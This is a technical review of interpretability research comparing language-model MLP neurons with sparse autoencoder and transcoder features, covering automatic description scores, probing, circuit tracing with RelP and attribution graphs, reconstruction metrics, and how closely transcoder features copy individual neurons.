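In automatic description, a language model describes a unit from texts that activate it. A model then predicts where else the unit is active, using only the description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compares several versions of the prediction step. In simulation, the model predicts how strongly the unit fires at every token. In detection, it decides whether a whole text activates the unit. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked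 tokens in a text activate the unit. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

The versions can give the same description different scores. One feature fires on words like "is" in certain contexts, and its description mentions verbs that link a subject to further information. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing because it identifies the right kind of word, but only 0.43 on detection because it is too vague about the context.

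The choice of example texts also affects the description. For one feature, a model given only the strongest examples described buffers that separate or protect things. When it was given examples from the whole activation range, its description also included "buff" and "Buffy", and the fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95.

Sparse probing starts from a concept people have already labelled, such as the language of a text. The researcher picks the k units whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, trains a simple classifier on those units and tests it on new texts. With k = 1, a high score means a single unit separates the two groups.

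The absorption score measures how much of the signal for a word's first letter comes from narrower features, such as one for the word "short", instead of the general feature for that letter. A lower score is better.

Disentanglement tests measure whether a researcher can change one property without changing others. In RAVEL, the researcher edits the units linked to one fact about an entity, such as Japan's continent. The causality score is how often that fact changes in the model's answers, and the isolation score is how often other facts, such as the capital, stay the same. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men. The researcher switches off the units most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns. If accuracy rises from 60% to 66%, and a classifier trained on the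 true concept reaches 90%, the score is 6/30, or 0.2.

The sort test checks whether a unit's examples belong together. A language model receives ten excerpts that activate unit A, ten that activate unit B, and one more from either unit. It has to assign the last excerpt to A or B, and random guessing would be right half the time.

### The case for dictionaries

Paulo and colleagues scored each description on 100 texts that activate the unit and 100 that do not, so guessing would score about 0.5. The activating texts included ten from each tenth of the unit's activation range. A neuron counted as active at a token only if its activation was among the 32 largest there. The table gives median scores.

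| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE on the residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE on the MLP output | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Randomly assigned descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

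Llama's neurons did no better than the features of an SAE with random weights. The SAE on the MLP output gives the fairest comparison, because its features and the neurons come from the same part of the model. The gap between those features and the neurons is about 0.25.

A unit with a low score can still be meaningful. One SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B had a detection score of only 0.6, but activating it made the model write words about reputation. Its effect on the output was much easier to describe than the texts that activate it. The same may be true of some neurons, but Paulo and colleagues report such interventions only for SAE features.

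### Benchmark results for neurons

Ye and colleagues judged neurons more favourably using SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They tested middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with public SAEs trained on MLP outputs and, for Gemma, a public transcoder. They scored the neurons twice, first with all activations and then with only the ten largest at each token. The last column gives scores for neurons in a randomly initialised network.

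| Test | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description, Gemma | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Description, Llama | 0.817 | – | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.656 |
| Probing, Gemma | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Probing, Llama | 0.879 | – | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| Absorption, Gemma | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
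| Absorption, Llama | 0.097 | – | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| SCR, Gemma | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| SCR, Llama | 0.219 | – | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.053 |

The SAEs' descriptions scored about 0.07 higher than the full set of neurons' descriptions, but only 0.01 higher than the top 10's. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reran the SAEBench tests on one unchanged SAE to see how much the scores vary by chance. Two description scores need to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. By that rough guide, the SAEs' lead over all neurons is real, but their lead over the top 10 could be noise.

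The description scores mean little in absolute terms. As Ye and colleagues describe the test, a language model labels 14 texts, two of which activate the unit. A model that always answered "not active" would be right 86% of the time, higher than any description score in the table.

Keeping only the top 10 neurons helped with description but lowered probing scores below those of the untrained network. Neurons also have almost no absorption, but the same is true of the untrained network, so an absorption score near zero doesn't show that a set of units represents general properties well.

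The SAEs lead most clearly on SCR, but Chanin advises against using that test. In some settings, SCR scores got worse the longer an SAE trained, and on artificial data with known features, they could be negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality. Ye and colleagues also found SCR unstable.

RAVEL doesn't settle the comparison either, because the causality scores were at most 0.012 for every method, meaning the edits almost never changed the intended fact. The isolation scores of 0.94 to 0.99 are unimpressive because an edit that does nothing also leaves every other fact unchanged. Chanin measured a causality score of 0.68 for an SAE on Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, so the output of a single MLP block may be a poor place for such edits.

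Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs and transcoders offer only limited advantages over neurons. The evidence supports this for strong activations, but the full set of neurons is harder to describe. Most of the transcoder's features have no close match among the neurons, so similar scores do not imply similar features.

### A blind rating of 200 features

Ye and colleagues also had one author rate 50 random units of each kind from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. This author saw the ten texts that activated each unit most, without knowing where the unit came from. Surface patterns include particular words or punctuation marks, and concepts include topics and sentiments.

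| Units | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top 10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The annotator found 27 of the 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 15 SAE features, 14 units from the full set of neurons and 18 from the top-10 version. With samples of 50, differences of three or four units could easily be chance, but the transcoder leads the SAE by 12 and the full set of neurons by 13. Most of this lead comes from units that respond to surface patterns, while the number that respond to concepts is similar in all four samples.

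The result depends on one person's judgement. Dunefsky and colleagues had found a clear pattern in 38 of 50 SAE features from Pythia-410M, far more than the 15 here, so the rater, the model and the SAE all seem to affect the result. The annotator also saw only the strongest examples, which tend to make polysemantic neurons look more interpretable than they are.

In a second task, the annotator guessed which of four sources each unit came from. They recognised 86% of the units from the full set of neurons, using the size and spread of the activations rather than their meaning. Accuracy for the other three kinds was between 13% and 28%, with 25% expected by chance.

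### Strong and weak activations

The two sets of description results conflict most clearly for Llama 3.1 8B. In the SAEBench test, the top 10 neurons came within 0.01 of the SAE. In the test by Paulo and colleagues, the top 32 neurons trailed the SAE on MLP outputs by about 0.25 and barely beat chance.

The range of activations sampled could explain some of this. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran sort tests on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge and 500 trials per setting. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from each unit's ten strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from ten equal slices of the activation range.

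A neuron therefore tends to have a clear theme when it fires most strongly and a mixture of themes at lower levels. Paulo and colleagues sampled all levels equally, which puts neurons at a disadvantage but is closer to the range of activations an analyst sees in ordinary text. Raising the cutoff from 10 to 32 neurons per token also includes weaker activations. The tests also differ in other ways, such as the share of activating texts, so the activation range may not explain the whole gap.

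### What probing misses

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared neurons and dictionaries on 113 probing tasks from Kantamneni et al. (2025), which cover properties such as sentiment, programming code, toxicity and factual recall. Sign-split neurons had a higher average AUC than the dictionary in each of nine comparisons across Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, whether the classifier used 1, 4 or 16 units. On Gemma 3 4B, a single neuron averaged 0.877 and a single transcoder feature 0.849. Neurons scored higher on 70 of the 113 tasks and features on 18, with 25 ties.

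These gaps are unlikely to be noise. Chanin found that this suite was the most repeatable of the tests in the audit and that even accuracy differences below 0.01 were meaningful. But a repeatable test may still not measure how easy a unit is to interpret.

The tasks that dictionaries won were consistently about detecting two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski created 1,500 more tasks of this kind. For "social security", the classifier had to separate texts containing the phrase from texts with "security" without "social" before it, or "social" without "security" after it. Neurons reached a mean AUC of 0.988, probably through small groups of neurons working together. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, a single neuron averaged only 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, while eight neurons together averaged 0.98 to 0.99. A single transcoder feature averaged 0.96 to 0.99.

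Shabalin and Piotrowski then took the best-scoring single unit for each phrase and looked up the text that activates it most. That text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and 0.0% for neurons.

A high probing score shows that a unit's activation carries information about a concept, but the unit may respond mainly to something else. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on texts containing "social security", 1 on texts with only one of the two words, and 9 on texts about horse racing. The test contains no texts about horse racing, so every text with the phrase ranks above every text without it, and the neuron's AUC is 1. But an analyst who sees the neuron fire strongly should expect horse racing.

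The neurons' better results on the 113 tasks are therefore weak evidence that they are easier to interpret. The dictionary features' results in that comparison need the same caution, because Shabalin and Piotrowski report the check on top examples only for the phrases.

The 75.6% figure also does not hold for transcoders in general. On Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once matched the phrase in 21.7% of cases. A standard TopK transcoder had a similar AUC but matched in only 2.6%, and neurons matched in 0.6%. The phrase tests cover only the first six layers, and earlier work suggests that neurons respond to more unrelated things in early layers than in later ones.

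Neurons may be easier to interpret when a block has more of them. A mixture-of-experts model splits the MLP block into many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Each layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 128 routed experts with 704 neurons each, about 90,000 in total, compared with 10,240 in a Gemma 3 4B block. For neurons in the routed experts, the top example contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases, close to the better Qwen transcoder. This suggests that part of the dictionaries' advantage comes from having many units that are rarely active. However, only one mixture-of-experts model was tested, and it differs from Gemma 3 4B in more than the number of neurons.

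### High scores without learning

A unit can also be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with randomized weights. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the feature descriptions scored about as well as those from the trained version. In small models, the trained version had a clearer advantage.

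One likely reason is that even a random network gives each token a consistent starting vector. An SAE can then find features that fire on a single word, which are easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores dropped to near chance. They also measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, while features from random models usually stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The trained models' features were therefore more abstract, but the description scores often didn't reflect this difference.

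The untrained network in the SAEBench results provides a baseline for neurons, but an SAE trained on that network might score higher than the network's neurons. If so, part of the SAEs' lead over neurons in description scores could come from dictionary training itself, which favours sparse, easily described units whatever the model has learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted the SAE instead. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder directions at random values, or let the decoder directions move only slightly from a random start. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on description, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts with RAVEL.

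The restricted SAEs were only partly random. When the decoder directions were fixed, for example, the encoder could still learn when each feature should fire. An SAE with entirely random weights fails the description test, scoring about 0.55 in Paulo and colleagues' measurements. The tests can therefore identify a dictionary that has learned nothing, but they are barely sensitive to whether its directions are the ones the model uses.

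Some interpretability measures are better than others at distinguishing learned features from random baselines. In image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that scores based on matching features to labelled concepts fell sharply for untrained SAEs and for random activations, while another interpretability score hardly changed.

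## Tracing circuits through neurons or through learned features

A circuit is a small set of units and connections that produces one behaviour, such as choosing "have" over "has" after a plural subject. Neurons that are hard to describe across all text could still form small circuits, because a single prompt involves only part of what each neuron does. Researchers can ask whether a circuit needs more neurons than learned features, and whether a model still works when only the selected units run.

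### Scoring a circuit

Testing a circuit requires a number m that measures the behaviour. For verb agreement, m is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. Arora and colleagues keep the real activations of the circuit's units and fix every other unit at its average activation over a dataset, a method called mean ablation. They compare four averages of m: m(M) for the intact model, m(∅) with every unit ablated, m(C) with only the circuit intact, and m(rest) with only the circuit ablated.

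Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Suppose the intact model favours "have" by 4 points and the fully ablated model favours it by 0. If the circuit alone favours it by 3.6 and the rest of the model alone by 0.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

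Completeness reveals backup units that faithfulness misses. If either of two neurons can produce the right verb alone, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, the best score. But when that neuron is ablated, the other still produces the right verb, so completeness is also 1, the worst score.

### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues used a benchmark by Marks and colleagues with four sentence templates. One template produces "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", and a singular version, which should continue with "has". For each template, Arora and colleagues chose the units with the highest importance scores on 300 pairs and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs.

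In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of hidden activations (the neurons' a values) were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. With the better of two scoring methods, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That figure counts a neuron separately at each token position, and the model has about 459,000 distinct neurons. With that method, neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of features from public SAEs, even though the SAE circuits could include the reconstruction error as an extra unit. Results were similar for Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

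Attention ran normally in these tests, so the 200 neurons do not produce the behaviour by themselves. The agreement task is also simple and uses fixed templates, and the comparison covers SAEs but not transcoders.

Many of the neurons have recognisable roles. For the "secretaries" template, the important neurons at the subject are mostly in middle layers and track whether the noun is plural, while those at the last word before the verb are in late layers and track the verb's form. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 activates negatively on plural subjects in English, and its positive activations seem to favour plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese. Its automatic descriptions mention only the Portuguese word "podem" and "direct references to objects or concepts", so an analyst relying on them could miss the connection to plurals.

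### Why output coordinates are a poor baseline

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they used the coordinates of the block's output as the neuron baseline. The down projection has already mixed the contributions of all the neurons in those coordinates. Each neuron changes every coordinate in which its value vector has a nonzero entry. If a value vector is spread evenly over Llama's 4,096 coordinates, keeping 100 of them preserves 2.4% of its squared length. A circuit of output coordinates would need thousands of units to keep what one neuron writes.

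Arora and colleagues suggest that the hundredfold difference arises because only the hidden activations have a privileged basis. Consistent with this, the importance scores of hidden activations vary more than those of output coordinates and include more extreme values, so a few top units account for more of the total effect. The most important output coordinates are also concentrated in the last two layers, while the most important neurons are spread more evenly through the model.

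### How RelP measures importance

Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would be too slow, so researchers estimate their importance from gradients. A single gradient can underestimate a neuron's importance if the model's response levels off. Suppose the response m rises from 0 to 1 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, although ablating the neuron by setting its activation to 0 would reduce m from 1 to 0.

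Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path. If a neuron's activation is v on the original prompt and v′ on the paired prompt, its score is

(v − v′) × (average of ∂m/∂v between v′ and v)

In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct score of 1. Arora and colleagues approximated the average with ten backward passes through the model. This takes a lot of compute, and the estimates can be noisy in deep models.

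RelP, which Jafari and colleagues also developed in 2025, needs only one backward pass. It replaces the average gradient with the gradient of a simplified model, which gives the same output on the current prompt but treats some quantities as constants:

1. In RMSNorm, hold the root-mean-square size fixed.
2. In attention, hold fixed how strongly each position attends to the others.
3. In the gate, write Swish(g) as g times its sigmoid and hold the sigmoid fixed.
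4. Halve the gradient wherever it passes through the product of gate and up.

Halving prevents double counting. For the example neuron with g = 3 and u = 2, the sigmoid is 0.953, so the simplified activation is 0.953gu, or 5.7. Multiplying g by the gradient with respect to g gives 5.7, and the same calculation for u gives another 5.7, so the total is 11.4, twice the real activation. Without the halving, a path through ten gated blocks would be counted at 1,024 times its real value.

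Freezing the sigmoid matters most when the gate is slightly closed. At g ≈ −1.28, Swish is flat, so the ordinary gradient gives the gate projection zero attribution, even though the neuron's activation is −0.56 for u = 2. With the sigmoid frozen and the gradient halved, g and u each get an attribution of −0.28.

These scores divide up an activation and do not predict the effect of a small change. At g = 3 and u = 2, RelP's gradient with respect to g is 0.95, while the true gradient is 2.18. RelP also always splits credit equally between g and u, so it cannot show which projection carries the relevant information. But Arora and colleagues used the simplified model only to help choose the units, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

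RelP improved neuron circuits enough to match SAE circuits. It only slightly improved circuits built from SAEs on MLP outputs, and did not improve those built from SAEs on the residual stream. RelP's advantage was smaller on a benchmark that ranks whole attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1. Its average error there was 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the better version of integrated gradients and 0.08 for a simpler method that uses one ordinary gradient.

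A circuit consists of connections as well as neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, RelP needed about 100,000 connections to preserve more than 80% of the behaviour. No one could read a diagram with that many connections, even though it contains few neurons.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues had studied the same task in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder and found separate features for the steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

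RelP selected 257 neurons whose scores were at least 0.5% of the total. From these, the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the categories in the earlier study, but this is weak evidence by itself because the researchers knew those categories and left out more than 200 neurons.

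The steering experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", at least one factor changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions about state capitals. The neuron therefore seems to help turn a state into its capital. Researchers found it without training a dictionary.

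### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

Lindsey and colleagues traced their circuit with an attribution graph, a diagram of the computation behind one prediction. Ameisen and colleagues build these graphs from active transcoder features, the prompt's tokens and the possible next tokens. The strength of a connection between two features is the first feature's activation times the fixed weight between them, with attention strengths and normalisation sizes held constant as in RelP.

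Transcoders reconstruct each block imperfectly, so the graph also needs error nodes, which add what the features missed so that the graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. But error nodes have no incoming connections, so an analyst cannot trace an influence back past one. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, and the team could not find out what had triggered the refusal. A graph that includes every neuron needs no error nodes for the MLP blocks, but it would be far too large to read.

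The replacement score measures this problem as the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens, with the rest coming from error nodes. In one example, the score was 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders.

Neither neurons nor features can explain a step that attention performs. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answers "B" because of a feature for tokens after "(B)". It does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information determined which tokens the model attended to.

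Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons by setting every neuron activation below a threshold to zero, and they tried a range of thresholds. Both types of transcoder substantially outperformed the neurons on reconstruction, interpretability and how often the substitute model predicted the same next token as the original model.

That baseline may underestimate neurons. Arora and colleagues object that it selects neurons by activation rather than by importance to the output. A single threshold also suits some layers better than others, because activation sizes differ between layers. In a gated block, the threshold would also remove every negative activation unless it applied to absolute values.

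### Lower KL but higher FVU

A substitute for a model's MLP blocks can match their outputs, the model's predictions, or both. The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, measures how far the substitute's output ŷ is from the block's real output y:

FVU = average of |y − ŷ|² / average of |y − ȳ|²

Here ȳ is the average output, so always predicting the average would give an FVU of 1. KL divergence compares the next-token probabilities p of the original model with the probabilities q of the substitute:

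KL = Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)), summed over all tokens t

The two measures can rank substitutes differently. Suppose a block writes (1, 10), and only the first coordinate affects the next token. A substitute that writes (1, 5) has a squared error of 25 but leaves the prediction unchanged, while one that writes (0, 10) has a squared error of 1 but changes the prediction.

Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active sign-split neurons in each block. In Gemma 3 4B, this pruning alone gave a high KL and an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. They think the normalisation that Gemma 3 applies after the MLP block is probably to blame. They then added a trained linear correction to the pruned output:

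ŷ = W_recon(a₁w_down,₁ + … + aₖw_down,ₖ) + b

The sum covers only the remaining neurons. With this correction, KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, as it did in other models, but the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) stayed higher. Adding a skip connection from the block's input reduced FVU further but did not improve KL divergence.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the neurons already contain what the model needs for its predictions, and that part of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect behaviour. However, the corrected substitute multiplies each neuron's value vector w_down by W_recon, so the neurons respond to the same inputs but write in new directions.

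### Is the KL comparison fair?

The correction had an advantage because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained it on both FVU and KL, using at least 41 million tokens. It could therefore learn to compensate for missing neurons in whatever way best preserved the predictions. Transcoders are usually trained without a KL term. The loss for Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoders has only reconstruction and sparsity terms, and Shabalin and Piotrowski list no KL term for the transcoders they trained themselves. They do not say how Google trained the public Gemma Scope transcoders in the comparison. For the JumpReLU SAEs in the first Gemma Scope release, *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a loss with only reconstruction and sparsity terms.

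A short period of KL training helps dictionaries too. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction error as usual, then added a KL term to the loss for the last 25 million tokens. A model's predictions get worse when it runs on an SAE's reconstructions, and adding the KL term reduced that damage by 20% to 50%.

Adding a small linear map or a small network after an SAE, similar to the correction applied to the neurons, achieved about 60% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Combining these corrections with fine-tuning added little, so Karvonen suggests that these corrections and fine-tuning all fix the same easily corrected error. A transcoder would probably benefit from a linear correction too, so at least part of the neurons' lead in KL may come from unequal training.

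Karvonen's results cannot show whether the lead would disappear, because they cover SAEs at a single layer. The comparison between neurons and transcoders uses whole substitute models, in which errors build up from layer to layer. A fair test would apply the same correction and KL training to the transcoders.

The neurons also have the disadvantage of far fewer trained weights. In Gemma 3 4B, W_recon has about 6.6 million weights per layer, while a transcoder with 262,144 features has about 1.3 billion. The neurons still do well with so few trained weights, which is evidence that they contain much of the information needed for the predictions, even if a fairer test changes the ranking.

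The claim that the remaining reconstruction error does not matter is less well supported. Karvonen notes that training on KL alone tends to make reconstruction worse, because different internal activations can lead to the same predictions. A substitute with low KL and high FVU might therefore match the original model's predictions through different internal computations. The correction's FVU term discourages this but does not rule it out.

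### Replacement scores favour some transcoders

The best transcoders still have higher replacement scores than pruned neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs from neurons and from transcoders on 30 prompts and compared them at equal numbers of active units per token. With 10 to 100 active units, the practical range for reading a graph, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. The score is 1 when all neurons are included, so neurons score lower only because a readable graph has to leave most of them out.

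This result is consistent with the neurons' lower KL. The linear correction can make up for missing neurons in the substitute model's predictions, but in a graph, whatever the units did not capture is still attributed to error nodes. This is a good reason to use Gemma Scope transcoders when the goal is to trace as much of a prediction as possible with few units. Transcoders also leave large gaps, however, with median replacement scores ranging from 0.40 to 0.66 across nine public sets.

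Neuron graphs can identify important neurons even when the graphs are incomplete. Shabalin and Piotrowski used an incomplete graph to study replies that express distress in Gemma 3 27B. They provoked these replies by repeatedly rejecting the model's answers to impossible puzzles. They then computed a direction in the residual stream that separates distressed replies from calmer ones, added it to the model's activations on a short prompt, and traced which neurons it affected. They used a language model to narrow the candidates to 41 neurons related to emotion, including one for words like "apology".

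Multiplying these neurons' value vectors by −4 reduced the share of distressed conversations from 66% to 31%, counting a conversation as distressed if a language model rated it at least 5 out of 10 for distress. Scores on two general benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA, did not change to three decimal places, so the edit did not simply damage the model. But reversing and quadrupling what a neuron writes is a much stronger intervention than switching it off, so the result does not show how much these neurons normally contribute to distressed replies.

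## How far transcoder features match the block's own weights

When Shabalin and Piotrowski traced the same model through neurons and through transcoder features, the two sets of graphs often contained near-duplicates, in which a feature and a neuron fired on the same texts, promoted the same words and connected to similar units. Transcoder training uses only the block's inputs and outputs, not its weights, so these matches suggest that training recovers part of the block's own structure. But most features in a dictionary have no near-duplicate neuron, and it is unclear what they correspond to in the block.

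### Matching a feature to a neuron

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose weights nearly copy those of one neuron. Its encoder must align with the sum or difference of w_up and w_gate (the neuron's effective encoders), and its decoder with w_down or −w_down, each with a cosine above a threshold that is usually 0.6 or 0.7. Matches this close are practically impossible by chance. In Gemma 3 4B, the best match for a random direction among the block's 20,480 sign-split neurons would have a cosine of about 0.08.

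Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the threshold by plotting every feature's two cosines. Most transcoders have a separate cluster of features that score high on both, though its edge varies from 0.6 to 0.9.

The encoder condition is essential because a feature can write in roughly the same direction as a neuron and still fire on quite different inputs. In one sample from Gemma 3 4B, every feature had a decoder cosine of at least 0.8 with some neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well the neuron's activation predicted when the feature fired, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The median score was 0.996 for encoder cosines above 0.85 and 0.956 for those between 0.7 and 0.85, but only 0.319 for those between 0.5 and 0.7.

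Even features that match a neuron well can fire much less often than it does. In layer 22, the median neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron, where a neuron counts as firing if it is among the 32 most active.

Effective encoders depend on the arbitrary scale of w_up, so the number of neuron features does too. But this effect is limited. If w_gate and w_up are orthogonal, a feature exactly halfway between them has an encoder cosine of at least 0.71 at any scale of w_up.

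### A small share of features, a large share of firings

The table gives results for public transcoders two-thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6.

| Model | Features in dictionary | Neuron features, % of dictionary | Neuron features, % of firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 262,000 | 15.6 | 73.7 |
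| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1 | 82.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 164,000 | 11.8 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 | 39.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2 | 59.2 |

The two percentages differ so much because neuron features fire, on average, more than ten times as often as other features. A random sample of features from the Gemma 3 4B dictionary will contain few neuron features, even though they make up most of the features active on a text.

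Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the rise with model size to the number of neurons, which grows while the dictionary stays the same size. This can explain only part of the rise at this depth, because the 27B model has about twice as many neurons per block as the 4B model but about four times as many neuron features.

Early layers have fewer neuron features. With a threshold of 0.7, neuron features account for 22% of firings in the first half of Gemma 3 4B and 53% in the second half. Early neurons may be too polysemantic to be worth copying. But in the smallest Qwen 3 model tested, the share falls from 26% in the first half to 14% in the second. In attribution graphs, neuron features make up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one transcoder, and at most 33% in the first third.

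Cross-layer transcoders also have neuron features. In the two that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, the more a feature writes to later layers, the less its encoder resembles any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This fits the suspicion that cross-layer features skip steps but does not prove it, because a feature that correctly summarises the work of several blocks would also fail to match a single neuron.

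### Why an earlier count found so few matches

In 2025, Ye and colleagues compared a transcoder with the neurons in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and got a different impression. They found that 66% of the transcoder's 16,384 features were unaligned with any neuron and only 3.2% were aligned.

Much of the disagreement comes from how Ye and colleagues counted. They called a feature aligned if its decoder had a cosine above 0.9 with some value vector, and unaligned if its highest cosine was below 0.3. The remaining 31% lay in between, and some of those would pass a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. The layer they studied is halfway through the model, where neuron features are often still becoming common. They also counted features instead of firings, so a feature that fires constantly counted as much as one that almost never fires.

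Two other differences affect their count. They matched only decoders, which should raise the count because it includes features that fire on different inputs from the neuron. But they searched for the highest cosine rather than the largest absolute value, so they would miss a feature that copies a neuron's negative activations, since its decoder points along −w_down.

In both studies, most dictionary features do not match a neuron. Ye and colleagues suggested that the transcoder may split neurons into simpler parts or invent features that the block does not have, but they could not tell which. Reading examples does not show which explanation is right either, because 28% of the unaligned features they inspected represented recognisable concepts.

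### Comparing responses to small changes

If a feature reflects something the block really does, the transcoder and the block should respond alike when the input changes slightly. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this response. Each entry gives the rate at which one output coordinate changes as one input coordinate rises. Shabalin and Piotrowski compare Jacobians as follows:

1. At a given input, multiply each neuron's w_down by the gradient of its activation, which gives the matrix w_down(∇a)ᵀ. The sum over all neurons is the block's Jacobian.
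2. For each active transcoder feature, form the matrix deᵀ from its decoder d and encoder e. The sum is the transcoder's Jacobian.
3. Write out both matrices as long lists of numbers and take the cosine between them.
4. Average over many tokens, then repeat with only the neuron features or only the other features.

At the input (3, 2), a block with a single neuron, w_gate = (1, 0) and w_up = (0, 1), has an activation of 5.7 and a gradient of (2.18, 2.86). A transcoder feature with encoder (1, 1) and a decoder scaled to match the neuron's output gives a Jacobian cosine of 0.99. A feature with encoder (3, −1) and decoder 0.82w_down also writes about 5.7 times w_down at this input, but its cosine is only 0.32 because its output depends on the input differently from the neuron's.

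In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the block's. The neuron features alone matched that score, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. Results were similar in the late layers of six public Gemma transcoders, except in the last few, where the other features contributed more.

This is partly true by construction. The block's Jacobian is a sum over neurons, so a near-copy of an active neuron is bound to overlap with it. But a feature that combines neurons could score just as high. Suppose two neurons respond equally strongly, and their reading and writing directions are all at right angles. A copy of either neuron has a cosine of 0.71 with the block, and so does a single feature that reads the sum of their reading directions and writes the sum of their writing directions. The other features' low scores are therefore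 informative.

The limit on the number of active features does not explain the transcoder's low overall score. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues used the same measure to compare transcoders with an alternative that applies whole matrices instead of single features, and linked the transcoders' lower scores to this limit. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the best score possible under the limit. Keeping the same number of the block's own neurons came close to that score in late layers and beat the transcoders by 0.1 to 0.2.

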